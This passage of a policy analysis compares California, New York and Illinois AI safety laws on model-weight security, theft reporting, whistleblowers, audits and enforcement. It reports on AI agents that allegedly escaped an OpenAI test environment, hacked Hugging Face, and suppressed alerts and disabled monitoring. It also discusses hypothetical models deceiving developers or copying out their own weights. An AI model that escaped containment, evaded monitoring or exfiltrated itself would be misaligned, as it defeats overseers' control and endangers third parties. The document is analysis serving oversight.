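| Security clause | Names theft and escape of weights; no "reasonable" | Theft wording gone; still no "reasonable" | "Reasonable" protections for the model and controlled copies |
| Way out of the duty | Developer determines that the model is safe | None | None |
| Ban on training a model that is too risky | Yes | No | No |
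| Official guidance and best practice | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider official guidance | Developer must consider both |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labor | Same | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
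| Court-ordered deletion of weights | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

In June, the Assembly committee removed the theft wording and extended the clause to copies under the developer's control. Its analysis does not explain why it cut the wording. The committee may have considered it redundant, since a ban on unauthorized access already covers most thefts. The ban less clearly covers inadvertent release, because when a company accidentally posts its own weights, there is arguably no unauthorized access until a stranger downloads them. The most significant change to the clause was the addition of "reasonable" later in the summer. Under the earlier wording, one could have argued that any successful theft showed the protections to be inadequate.

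Other changes broadened the duty. Under the February draft, a developer could avoid it by making a "positive safety determination", a certified finding that the model would have no hazardous capability. Later drafts renamed this a "limited duty exemption", and the June committee abolished it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also closed a loophole important to weight security. The earlier text treated even an exact copy of a model as a "derivative" and exempted derivatives from most duties, so a developer could have copied the file onto other machines and claimed the copy was exempt.

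The removal of the training ban deserves more attention than it gets. Under the February draft, a developer could not begin training a model while an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This arguably included the risk from thieves, which would have barred a company from training a dangerous model it could not guard. The final text allowed the developer to go ahead if its protections were reasonable.

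The February draft would have created a specialist regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications and issue standards. The final text also replaced this division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including an expert in CBRN weapons and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board would have approved regulations on thresholds and audits, and the Attorney General would have enforced the bill.

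### The argument over the bill

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener's page on the California Senate website lists cybersecurity among the "basic precautions" that developers of extremely powerful models should take. The nonprofit news outlet CalMatters reported in August 2024 that supporters included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and whistleblowers who had worked at OpenAI. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1, and the Assembly then passed it 48 to 15.

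The public dispute over SB 1047 was mostly about testing, liability and who should regulate. Very little of it was about securing weights, but the outcome would also decide whether the security requirement became law.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could not use the bill's exemption because they had to show that a model was safe before training it, which they could not do without training it. The Assembly committee accepted the point and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have the full set of duties.

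Objections about open models were harder to answer. The Chamber objected that the bill would make developers liable for uses of their published weights that they could not control, and would force them to build in a shutdown. Meta said that the bill broke with California's "long tradition of fostering open-source innovation". The committee's amendments answered the shutdown objection by exempting copies beyond the developer's control, but they did not fully answer the one about liability. The original developer stayed responsible for modified versions until someone else had spent a large amount of computing power on fine-tuning, and the committee doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety over so wide a range of modifications. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked and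 possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The final text reduced the developer's responsibility to a duty of reasonable care, but a company that published a capable model would still have had to consider what others could turn it into with a small amount of fine-tuning.

The security duty itself would have been less of a burden on open developers, because they would have had to guard a covered model only until they published it. If a model was safe enough to publish, its theft a week earlier could hardly have been a catastrophe. But a developer would not have known whether its model was safe enough until it finished testing, and until then it would have needed the same protections as any other developer.

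Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, a step that CalMatters called unusual. They wrote in a letter, signed by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, among others, that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers at the expense of harms AI was already causing, and that it relied on testing standards that did not yet exist. The Assembly committee's analysis had anticipated the first objection, citing the view of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation which waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. On the second, the final text only called for developers to *consider* applicable guidance. Where none existed, the general test of reasonableness would have applied, which is workable but not very informative.

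OpenAI and other critics said they would rather have Congress regulate AI safety. This argument has some force for weapons and foreign hackers, since the federal government holds most of the relevant secrets and runs the agencies that track both. Wiener told reporters that he agreed in principle and probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. He said Congress was paralyzed and, apart from banning TikTok, had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s. He called the claim that companies would leave the state "tired". People had said the same about California's net neutrality and data privacy laws in 2018.

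CalMatters listed Anthropic as a supporter, which slightly overstates the company's position. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would back the bill only with amendments, and it particularly objected to the state punishing developers before any harm had occurred. The legislature restricted the penalties before the final vote. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. The compromise weakened the enforcement of weight security, because a company that guarded a model badly but had not yet had it stolen would usually have risked only an injunction.

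### The veto and the working group

Newsom gave two main reasons in his veto message. He wrote that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might also be dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of any large model, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

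None of these reasons concerned weight security. The complaint about size would apply to the security duty, since a small, specialized model may be well worth stealing and the bill would not have required its developer to protect it. The complaint about settings applies less well to security than to a company's choice of where to sell its product, because a thief can run a stolen model anywhere, even if the developer intended only harmless uses. Newsom also rejected critics' argument that California should leave national security to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

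He then asked a group of academics to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. It said developers tell the public too little about their security practices, which include the protection of weights, and about their safety practices, sources of training data, pre-release testing and the effects of released models. It recommended more disclosure on these subjects, whistleblower protections, third-party assessment and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It took no position on particular bills and did not propose a minimum level of security like the one in SB 1047.

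## When must a developer report stolen weights?

SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights within three days. The laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted require a report only once the theft has led to a death or an injury.

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 called a reportable event an "artificial intelligence safety incident". The term covered theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, and unauthorized access to them, if the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The first RAISE Act had the same list. In the version the New York State Senate passed, a theft counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". In practice, this test is hard to tell apart from California's.

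SB 53 uses a narrower term, *critical safety incident*, and the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 define it the same way. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
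4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the injury condition is in the final New York law. Even a minor injury to one person meets this condition, so the 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk doesn't apply to the first kind of incident.

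| | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | It demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act as first passed | It gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | It results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
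| Amended RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

The recipients under the first RAISE Act come from a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025).

### When the clock starts

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the reporting window as one of the main differences between California's law and New York's. The windows differ in both length and starting point. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief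 test.

Suppose police investigating a poisoning find a stolen copy of a model on a suspect's computer and tell the developer, but need another month to establish that he used it. The reporting periods in New York and Illinois arguably start when the police tell the developer, while California's may not start until they establish that the suspect used the model. In practice, a developer covered by all three laws will have to meet the shorter deadline.

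Three days is enough time to file the report, though it is short for an investigation. The developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report when it learns more. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the first three items as requirements of the original RAISE Act too.

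Every frontier developer must report, whatever its revenue, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. California's duty is already in force, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Illinois's presumably begins the same day, with the law's first provisions. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, starts the framework section in 2028 but sets no separate date for incident reports.

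All three enacted laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

### A theft that has not yet hurt anyone

Suppose an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model out of a developer's data center, and the developer notices the same day. The developer's own tests have already shown that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has been harmed yet. To compare the five texts, assume that all of them are in force and cover the model.

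SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have required the developer to report the theft by day 3. The developer would probably have had difficulty disputing that the theft "demonstrably" raised the risk, because its own assessment documents what the model can do and a stolen copy runs without the developer's filters. A developer could reasonably dispute this in some other cases, for example if the file was encrypted and the intruder didn't get the key.

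Under the three enacted laws, the developer owes no incident report on day 3 or day 15. California's longer deadline makes no difference because the event that would start the reporting period hasn't happened yet.

Suppose that on day 200 the thief, with the model's help, releases a pathogen that makes a dozen people seriously ill. If illness counts as bodily injury, as it presumably does, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. Once the developer learns of the connection, it has 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report to California. If the thief may attack again, the developer must also alert an authority within 24 hours.

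The hardest part for a developer may be learning that its stolen model was used in an attack. The model runs on the thief's machines, so the developer has no logs to check, and investigators may never establish which model the attacker used. SB 1047 would have required developers, before releasing a model or putting it to ordinary use, to take reasonable care to ensure that its actions and any resulting critical harms could be reliably traced back to it. The enacted laws impose no such duty. If police arrest the thief on day 199 with a finished weapon that has hurt nobody, the theft never becomes reportable under the first item in the definition.

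Strictly read, the 24-hour rule does not require a report before the attack. It applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, and a theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. So a developer that learns on day 198 that the thief is about to release a pathogen has no clear duty under these laws to warn anyone, although it would be very surprising if the developer kept quiet.

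This gap looks like a drafting accident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the 24-hour rule in July 2025, when the bill still treated any unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident. The legislature then narrowed the definition but kept the rule. The committee's September analysis gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as its example of when a developer must alert law enforcement, even though such a weapon may not have hurt anyone yet. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally in light of its purposes, and a court might close the gap on that basis, but it would have to disregard the words "results in death or bodily injury".

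### Whether the rest of the definition catches the theft earlier

The other three kinds of incident don't make theft by a human reportable on its own. The second and third require harm, and the fourth requires no injury but covers only deception by the model.

Theft by an AI system could be different. If a model deceives its developer and copies its own weights to an outside server, the incident could be reportable under the fourth item before anyone is harmed, provided that it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The second item might also apply if an AI system steals another company's weights without meaningful human oversight, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by an unsupervised model. However, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion, and it is arguable whether a company that still has its own copy of the weights has "lost" property worth that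 much.

Read literally, the injury condition also has odd results. If armed robbers hurt a guard while taking a storage device from a data center, the theft arguably resulted in bodily injury, so the developer has to report it at once. The developer has no such duty if an intruder copies the same file over the network, even though the stolen model is the same.

A large developer that doesn't report a theft could still break the law by what it later says about its security. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would break this rule if it announced that its weights had never left its control, knowing that they had, but not if it said nothing.

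### Why California added the injury condition

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights, and any modification or exfiltration of them. By the 5 September version, these incidents had to be reported only if they resulted in harm. According to the September analysis, the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The analysis does not explain why this was the right limit for stolen weights.

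The stakeholder letters in the analysis by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) don't explain it either. The bill's sponsors praised its "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents", but they seem to have been describing an earlier draft, since they named the Attorney General as the recipient of the reports. The definition they praised may well have been the one that included every theft. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and warned that the bill's publication requirements could expose weaknesses to attackers. Neither letter discusses when a company should report a theft.

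There is a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording. It had no test of seriousness, and it covered every foundation model a large developer had, including small and outdated ones. An employee could have triggered a report to the state by opening the wrong folder. An office that receives hundreds of reports may overlook the one that matters, and companies might respond by looking less hard for intrusions. Injury is also easier to prove than increased risk, which lawyers can dispute for years.

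A second argument for fewer reports is that they can help attackers. A description of how an intruder got in is useful to the next intruder, especially before the company has fixed the weakness, and a state office that collects such descriptions becomes a target itself. According to SB 53's findings, incident reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The law already addresses much of this risk by exempting the reports from California's public records act and requiring the state to strongly consider cybersecurity before passing them on. The short statement that the law requires also need not include technical details.

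The objection to the injury condition is that a report would come too late to serve as a warning. Nobody can recall a stolen file, so a report would be most useful between the theft and an attack. Making a biological weapon takes time, and in those weeks or months the police could look for the thief, health agencies could prepare, and other developers could check their systems for the same intruder. The committee wrote in both July and September that the reporting system should identify potential harms and mitigate them "before escalating into catastrophes". The July definition fitted that description much better than the definition the legislature passed.

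The condition also limits what the state can learn from its own figures. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A year with no reported thefts could mean either that security was excellent or that several thefts occurred but have not yet hurt anyone.

California could have used increased risk as the test, as SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both did. SB 53 uses a version of this test for deceptive models. The July draft covered all such deception outside tests, but by September the deception had to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Adding the same words to the provision on weights would have excluded the case of the employee in the wrong folder and still covered the theft in the hypothetical. There is no published explanation for why the legislature treated the two provisions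 differently, and the injury condition seems hard to defend when this alternative was available.

New York may be able to partly fix this without a new statute. Its office can adopt rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. The listed examples include information after a critical safety incident, but the list is not exhaustive, so the office could try to require developers to report serious thefts before any injury occurs. A developer would probably object that such a rule rewrites the legislature's definition of an incident. California's agencies have less room to act, since the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations need not cover what counts as an incident.

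### What an employee may disclose

Until someone is injured, the state may depend on an employee to learn of a theft. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which covers all foundation models and includes theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as injury. A company whose valuable, secret weights are stolen has arguably suffered damage to its property. On that reading, the theft in the hypothetical is a critical safety incident under this chapter on day 0, though the company still doesn't have to report it.

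The chapter uses the wider definition only to identify "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An engineer who guards the weights is clearly a covered employee, and would probably have been one under the narrower definition too.

Under a separate test for disclosures, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities create a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" or that the developer has violated SB 53. An engineer who knows that a thief has a model capable of helping with biological weapons has a good argument on the first ground. The definition of catastrophic risk includes the developer's storage of the model, so the argument holds even though the company might answer that the danger comes from the thief. The second ground would apply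 if, for example, a large developer had ignored the security practices in its own published framework, but keeping quiet about a theft that has injured nobody is not in itself a violation.

The engineer may take this information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Attorney General may then pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The engineer's permitted recipients don't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though members of the public can report incidents to that office. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

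If the company retaliates, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Employees outside the covered group can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it is less useful here because it protects reports of legal violations, and the theft may not involve one.

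The July draft protected all employees and outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk. The final law dropped contractors and limited the special protections to covered employees, so a consultant who investigates a break-in for the developer has no protection under the chapter. Illinois has the same two grounds for disclosure and adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed whistleblower protection as something California's law had and the first RAISE Act lacked, and New York's legislators did not add it when they rewrote the act.

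## Who checks that developers secure their weights as they say?

No one in California routinely checks whether developers secure their weights as they say. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum security standard and provides for no inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, and that requirement doesn't start until 2028.

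### What the companies have promised

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). When Anthropic announced the plan, which it calls the Frontier Compliance Framework, it said the plan covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and the risks of sabotage and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights.

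Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from its SB 53 compliance framework, and the policy may go further than the law requires. SB 53 penalizes a company that breaks its compliance framework, so a stricter security promise made only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable in the same way. The company could still face legal consequences for making a misleading statement about that promise.

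Most of the industry had made promises about weights before any state required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies' policies and identifies weight security as a common component. The list includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The table compares the 2025 versions of these five policies, some of which the companies have since revised. Those versions predate SB 53, so the table shows what developers chose to promise before any state could penalize them for breaking their promises.

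| Company | Attackers it aimed to stop | Did protection rise with chemical or biological capability? | Controls it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not governments' targeted operations | Yes, to a stricter standard called ASL-3 | Two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outbound traffic, approved software only |
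| OpenAI | No particular class | Yes, when a model reached "High" capability | Layered defenses, restricted access, monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | For models near its CBRN threshold, those that RAND's SL2 should stop | Yes, though some AI-research capabilities called for higher levels | Referred to RAND's levels |
| Meta | No particular class | Yes, with access narrowing to a core team and then to a few experts | Limits on access |
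| xAI | A motivated attacker who does not work for a government | No, one standard for its models | Few specifics |

No company in the table promised security that would stop a leading government from stealing a model's weights at the point where the model becomes useful for weapons. Google DeepMind's choice of SL2 is the most surprising, since that level is not meant to stop organized crime or terrorist groups. The company reserved higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. That ordering makes more sense if the main worry is a rival government that wants to catch up than if it is a terrorist with a stolen AI biology assistant.

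Anthropic's ASL-3 standard makes an unusually explicit link between weapons and the security of model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two aims, to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people from illicitly obtaining the weights. Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The previous model had not required it, but Anthropic had begun preparing because it expected that later models might.

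*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes one of the controls, a limit on outbound traffic, for a general audience. The limit works because model weights are large files that take a long time to copy over a slow connection. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the company caps traffic leaving the secure area at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives the security staff a good chance of noticing. The cap does nothing against an insider who carries the weights out on a storage device, so a company needs other controls too.

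Outsiders can't verify much about a developer's security by reading its published policies. "Restricted access" could mean that 10 people can read the weights or that 500 can. Outsiders also can't see whether a company keeps a more precise promise, such as two-person approval, because the approvals happen inside its own systems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies both provided for independent security checks, but a company that commissions a check also decides how much of the result to publish.

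The enacted laws don't require a company to be more specific. They also let it redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and it must keep the full text for five years. A company that never writes down the details may have nothing to redact.

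### What a broken promise costs

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only large frontier developers face them. A company can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a prohibited false statement or fails to publish a required document, report a critical safety incident or follow its own framework. The penalty for not following the framework gives the security promises legal force. An early draft of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million.

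New York made a similar cut to its penalties. The first RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amended law allows up to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois bill has the same two limits, and it too leaves enforcement to the Attorney General and bars private citizens from suing over violations.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the leading developers, the share is far smaller. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

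If a company promises a security control that costs $5 million a year and quietly drops it, a single maximum penalty of $1 million leaves the company $4 million ahead after a year, even if the state is certain to find out. The total penalty could be higher if a court counts more than one violation. Nobody has litigated how to count them, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether a lapse that lasts 200 days is one violation or 200, or whether a company that fails to protect four models has broken its framework once or four times.

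The penalty clauses also provide only for money, and not for the court-ordered repairs that SB 1047 would have allowed.

Developers have other reasons to keep their promises. Customers and insurers would notice a public finding that a developer had lied about security, and if a stolen model later helped someone kill people, the victims' lawyers would use the finding in court. These pressures may well influence developers more than the fine does. But they depend on someone discovering the lapse, and the Attorney General also has to learn of it before suing.

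### The accusation against OpenAI under SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had classed the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests suggested that the model lacked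 this ability, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

The accusation did not concern weights. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The group's public allegation doesn't oblige the office to act.

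The dispute still shows how hard it can be to enforce a document that the defendant wrote. A company accused of a violation can argue about what the document meant and cite a later one that explains it. Security promises are at least as open to this defense as promises about testing. If a framework commits a company to "appropriate" limits on access, the state would have to prove what was appropriate and that the company had done less.

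The Midas Project could find its evidence by comparing OpenAI's framework with its safety report on the new model, because both were public. The enacted laws require such a report with each new frontier model, and a large developer's report must summarize the steps it took under its framework. The public gets no comparable report when a company changes who can open the weights file, so an accusation about weight security would almost certainly have to start with an employee.

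### The state's suit over escaped agents

California's largest case against a frontier developer so far relies on older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had got out of an OpenAI test environment and broken into the platform. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provisions.

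The size of the penalties under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how the court counts violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI admits losing control of agents, the total would be about $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. In 2022, however, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, largely by counting misleading communications about a medical product one by one. OpenAI has made many statements to many users, so counting any misleading ones individually could produce a much larger total.

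A second advantage of the older Unfair Competition Law is that it lets the state seek an injunction and the surrender of profits. The law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle treat a breach of SB 53 as a violation and seek a court order. California may end up using this route to make a developer fix poor security before a model is stolen.

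The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalizes that conduct if those policies are part of the published framework. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on any of it (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

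The core allegations concern agents that escaped rather than theft by outsiders, but two details are closer to weight security. The complaint alleges that experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. This does not mean they reached any weights, but people who guard weights worry about such access because an administrator can often grant permissions or switch off protections. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reported a claim in the suit that agents inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that relies on monitoring to catch someone copying the weights could miss it if its own models can turn the monitoring off.

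The investigation also shows roughly how much a company can leave out of its publications. By Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but told investigators of more than 80. The state had to investigate to learn the larger number. The Attorney General says that even with subpoenas he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed his office several times. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told her that the suit might produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A settlement could end the case before the public sees much of that evidence.

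Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, took a similar route on 12 November when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escaped agents and similar incidents at other companies. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) described the suit's goal as halting further development. Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, which helps explain why they chose the Unfair Competition Law. But that law requires a private plaintiff to show that it lost money or property.

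The Attorney General's office is still building its capacity to check technical claims. In February 2026, Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). By September, it was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Weight security would compete for attention with the office's other work, including its work on chatbots that harm children.

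The Attorney General's first annual report on whistleblower disclosures and the Office of Emergency Services' summary of incidents are due from January 2027. Both will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public would not learn from even a very alarming disclosure about a company's security which company it was.

### What the Illinois auditor will do

The engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

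The auditor must have demonstrated competence, which includes employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The text does not mention expertise in computer security. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result. It can still choose a different firm the following year, and that possibility gives auditors in any industry some reason to be lenient.

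The auditor's access is the strongest part of the scheme. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company published with redactions. To protect its secrets and its security, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying, removing material or taking notes. These limits are reasonable for files that describe how to reach the weights, but a ban on note-taking would make a long technical review difficult.

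The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework section of the law. The report must explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency agency. Both offices can request access to the report itself, but that access is also subject to redactions. Unlike California's Attorney General under SB 1047, Illinois officials may therefore learn that an auditor found a weakness without learning what it was, unless they obtain more through an investigation or a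 lawsuit.

The Illinois law also gives the emergency agency a source of money. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure of their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day. The agency needs staff to read the audits, and the fees can help pay them, but neither the fees nor the disclosures test a developer's security.

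### Why a clean audit doesn't mean the weights are safe

An audit of compliance asks whether the company did what it promised. A security test asks whether an attacker could take the weights anyway.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people must approve every request to read the weights. A compliance auditor looks at the access rules, samples some requests from the past year and confirms that each has two approvals. Security testers, often called a red team, try to get the file without making a request. They might steal an administrator's password, exploit a flaw in the backup system or persuade a technician to let them into the building. The developer could pass the audit and still lose the weights to the testers.

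The Illinois text doesn't stop an auditor from commissioning a test like this or asking for the results of earlier ones. An auditor that takes the assessment of internal controls seriously might do both. But the text doesn't require either, and a company could argue that an attempted break-in is not a "material" it must grant access to.

Because each company writes its own framework, audits can also make a less secure company look better than a more secure one. Suppose one company promises defenses at RAND's SL2 and achieves them, while another promises SL4 but reaches only SL3. The first gets a clean report and the second gets a list of deviations, although the second company's weights are better protected. The second company then has a reason to promise less next year. The auditor can point out that a framework omits a topic the law lists, but the law doesn't set a level of security for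 the auditor to measure the framework against.

In the Hugging Face attack, agents escaped OpenAI's "secure and isolated" testing environment through a software vulnerability. In an August letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that the company had not confirmed that the environment was secure and isolated. An auditor who read the design documents might still have found them satisfactory.

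Regular security tests also have limits. If a red team fails to steal the weights in three weeks, an intelligence service might still succeed in a year, and testing the most dangerous systems creates its own risks. But if the red team succeeded, the company would know that its defenses can be breached, which it can't learn from a list of completed procedures.

California's 2026 auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who would do these checks. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enroll with the state and to let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a proposal for state-approved private organizations to certify developers who volunteered, in return for some protection in lawsuits. Better auditors would help Illinois as well as California, because few firms understand both frontier models and high-end security. The original proposals would have improved the supply of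 auditors, but they did not require developers to let anyone test how they protect their weights, and SB 53 does not require this either.

### Are published promises enough?

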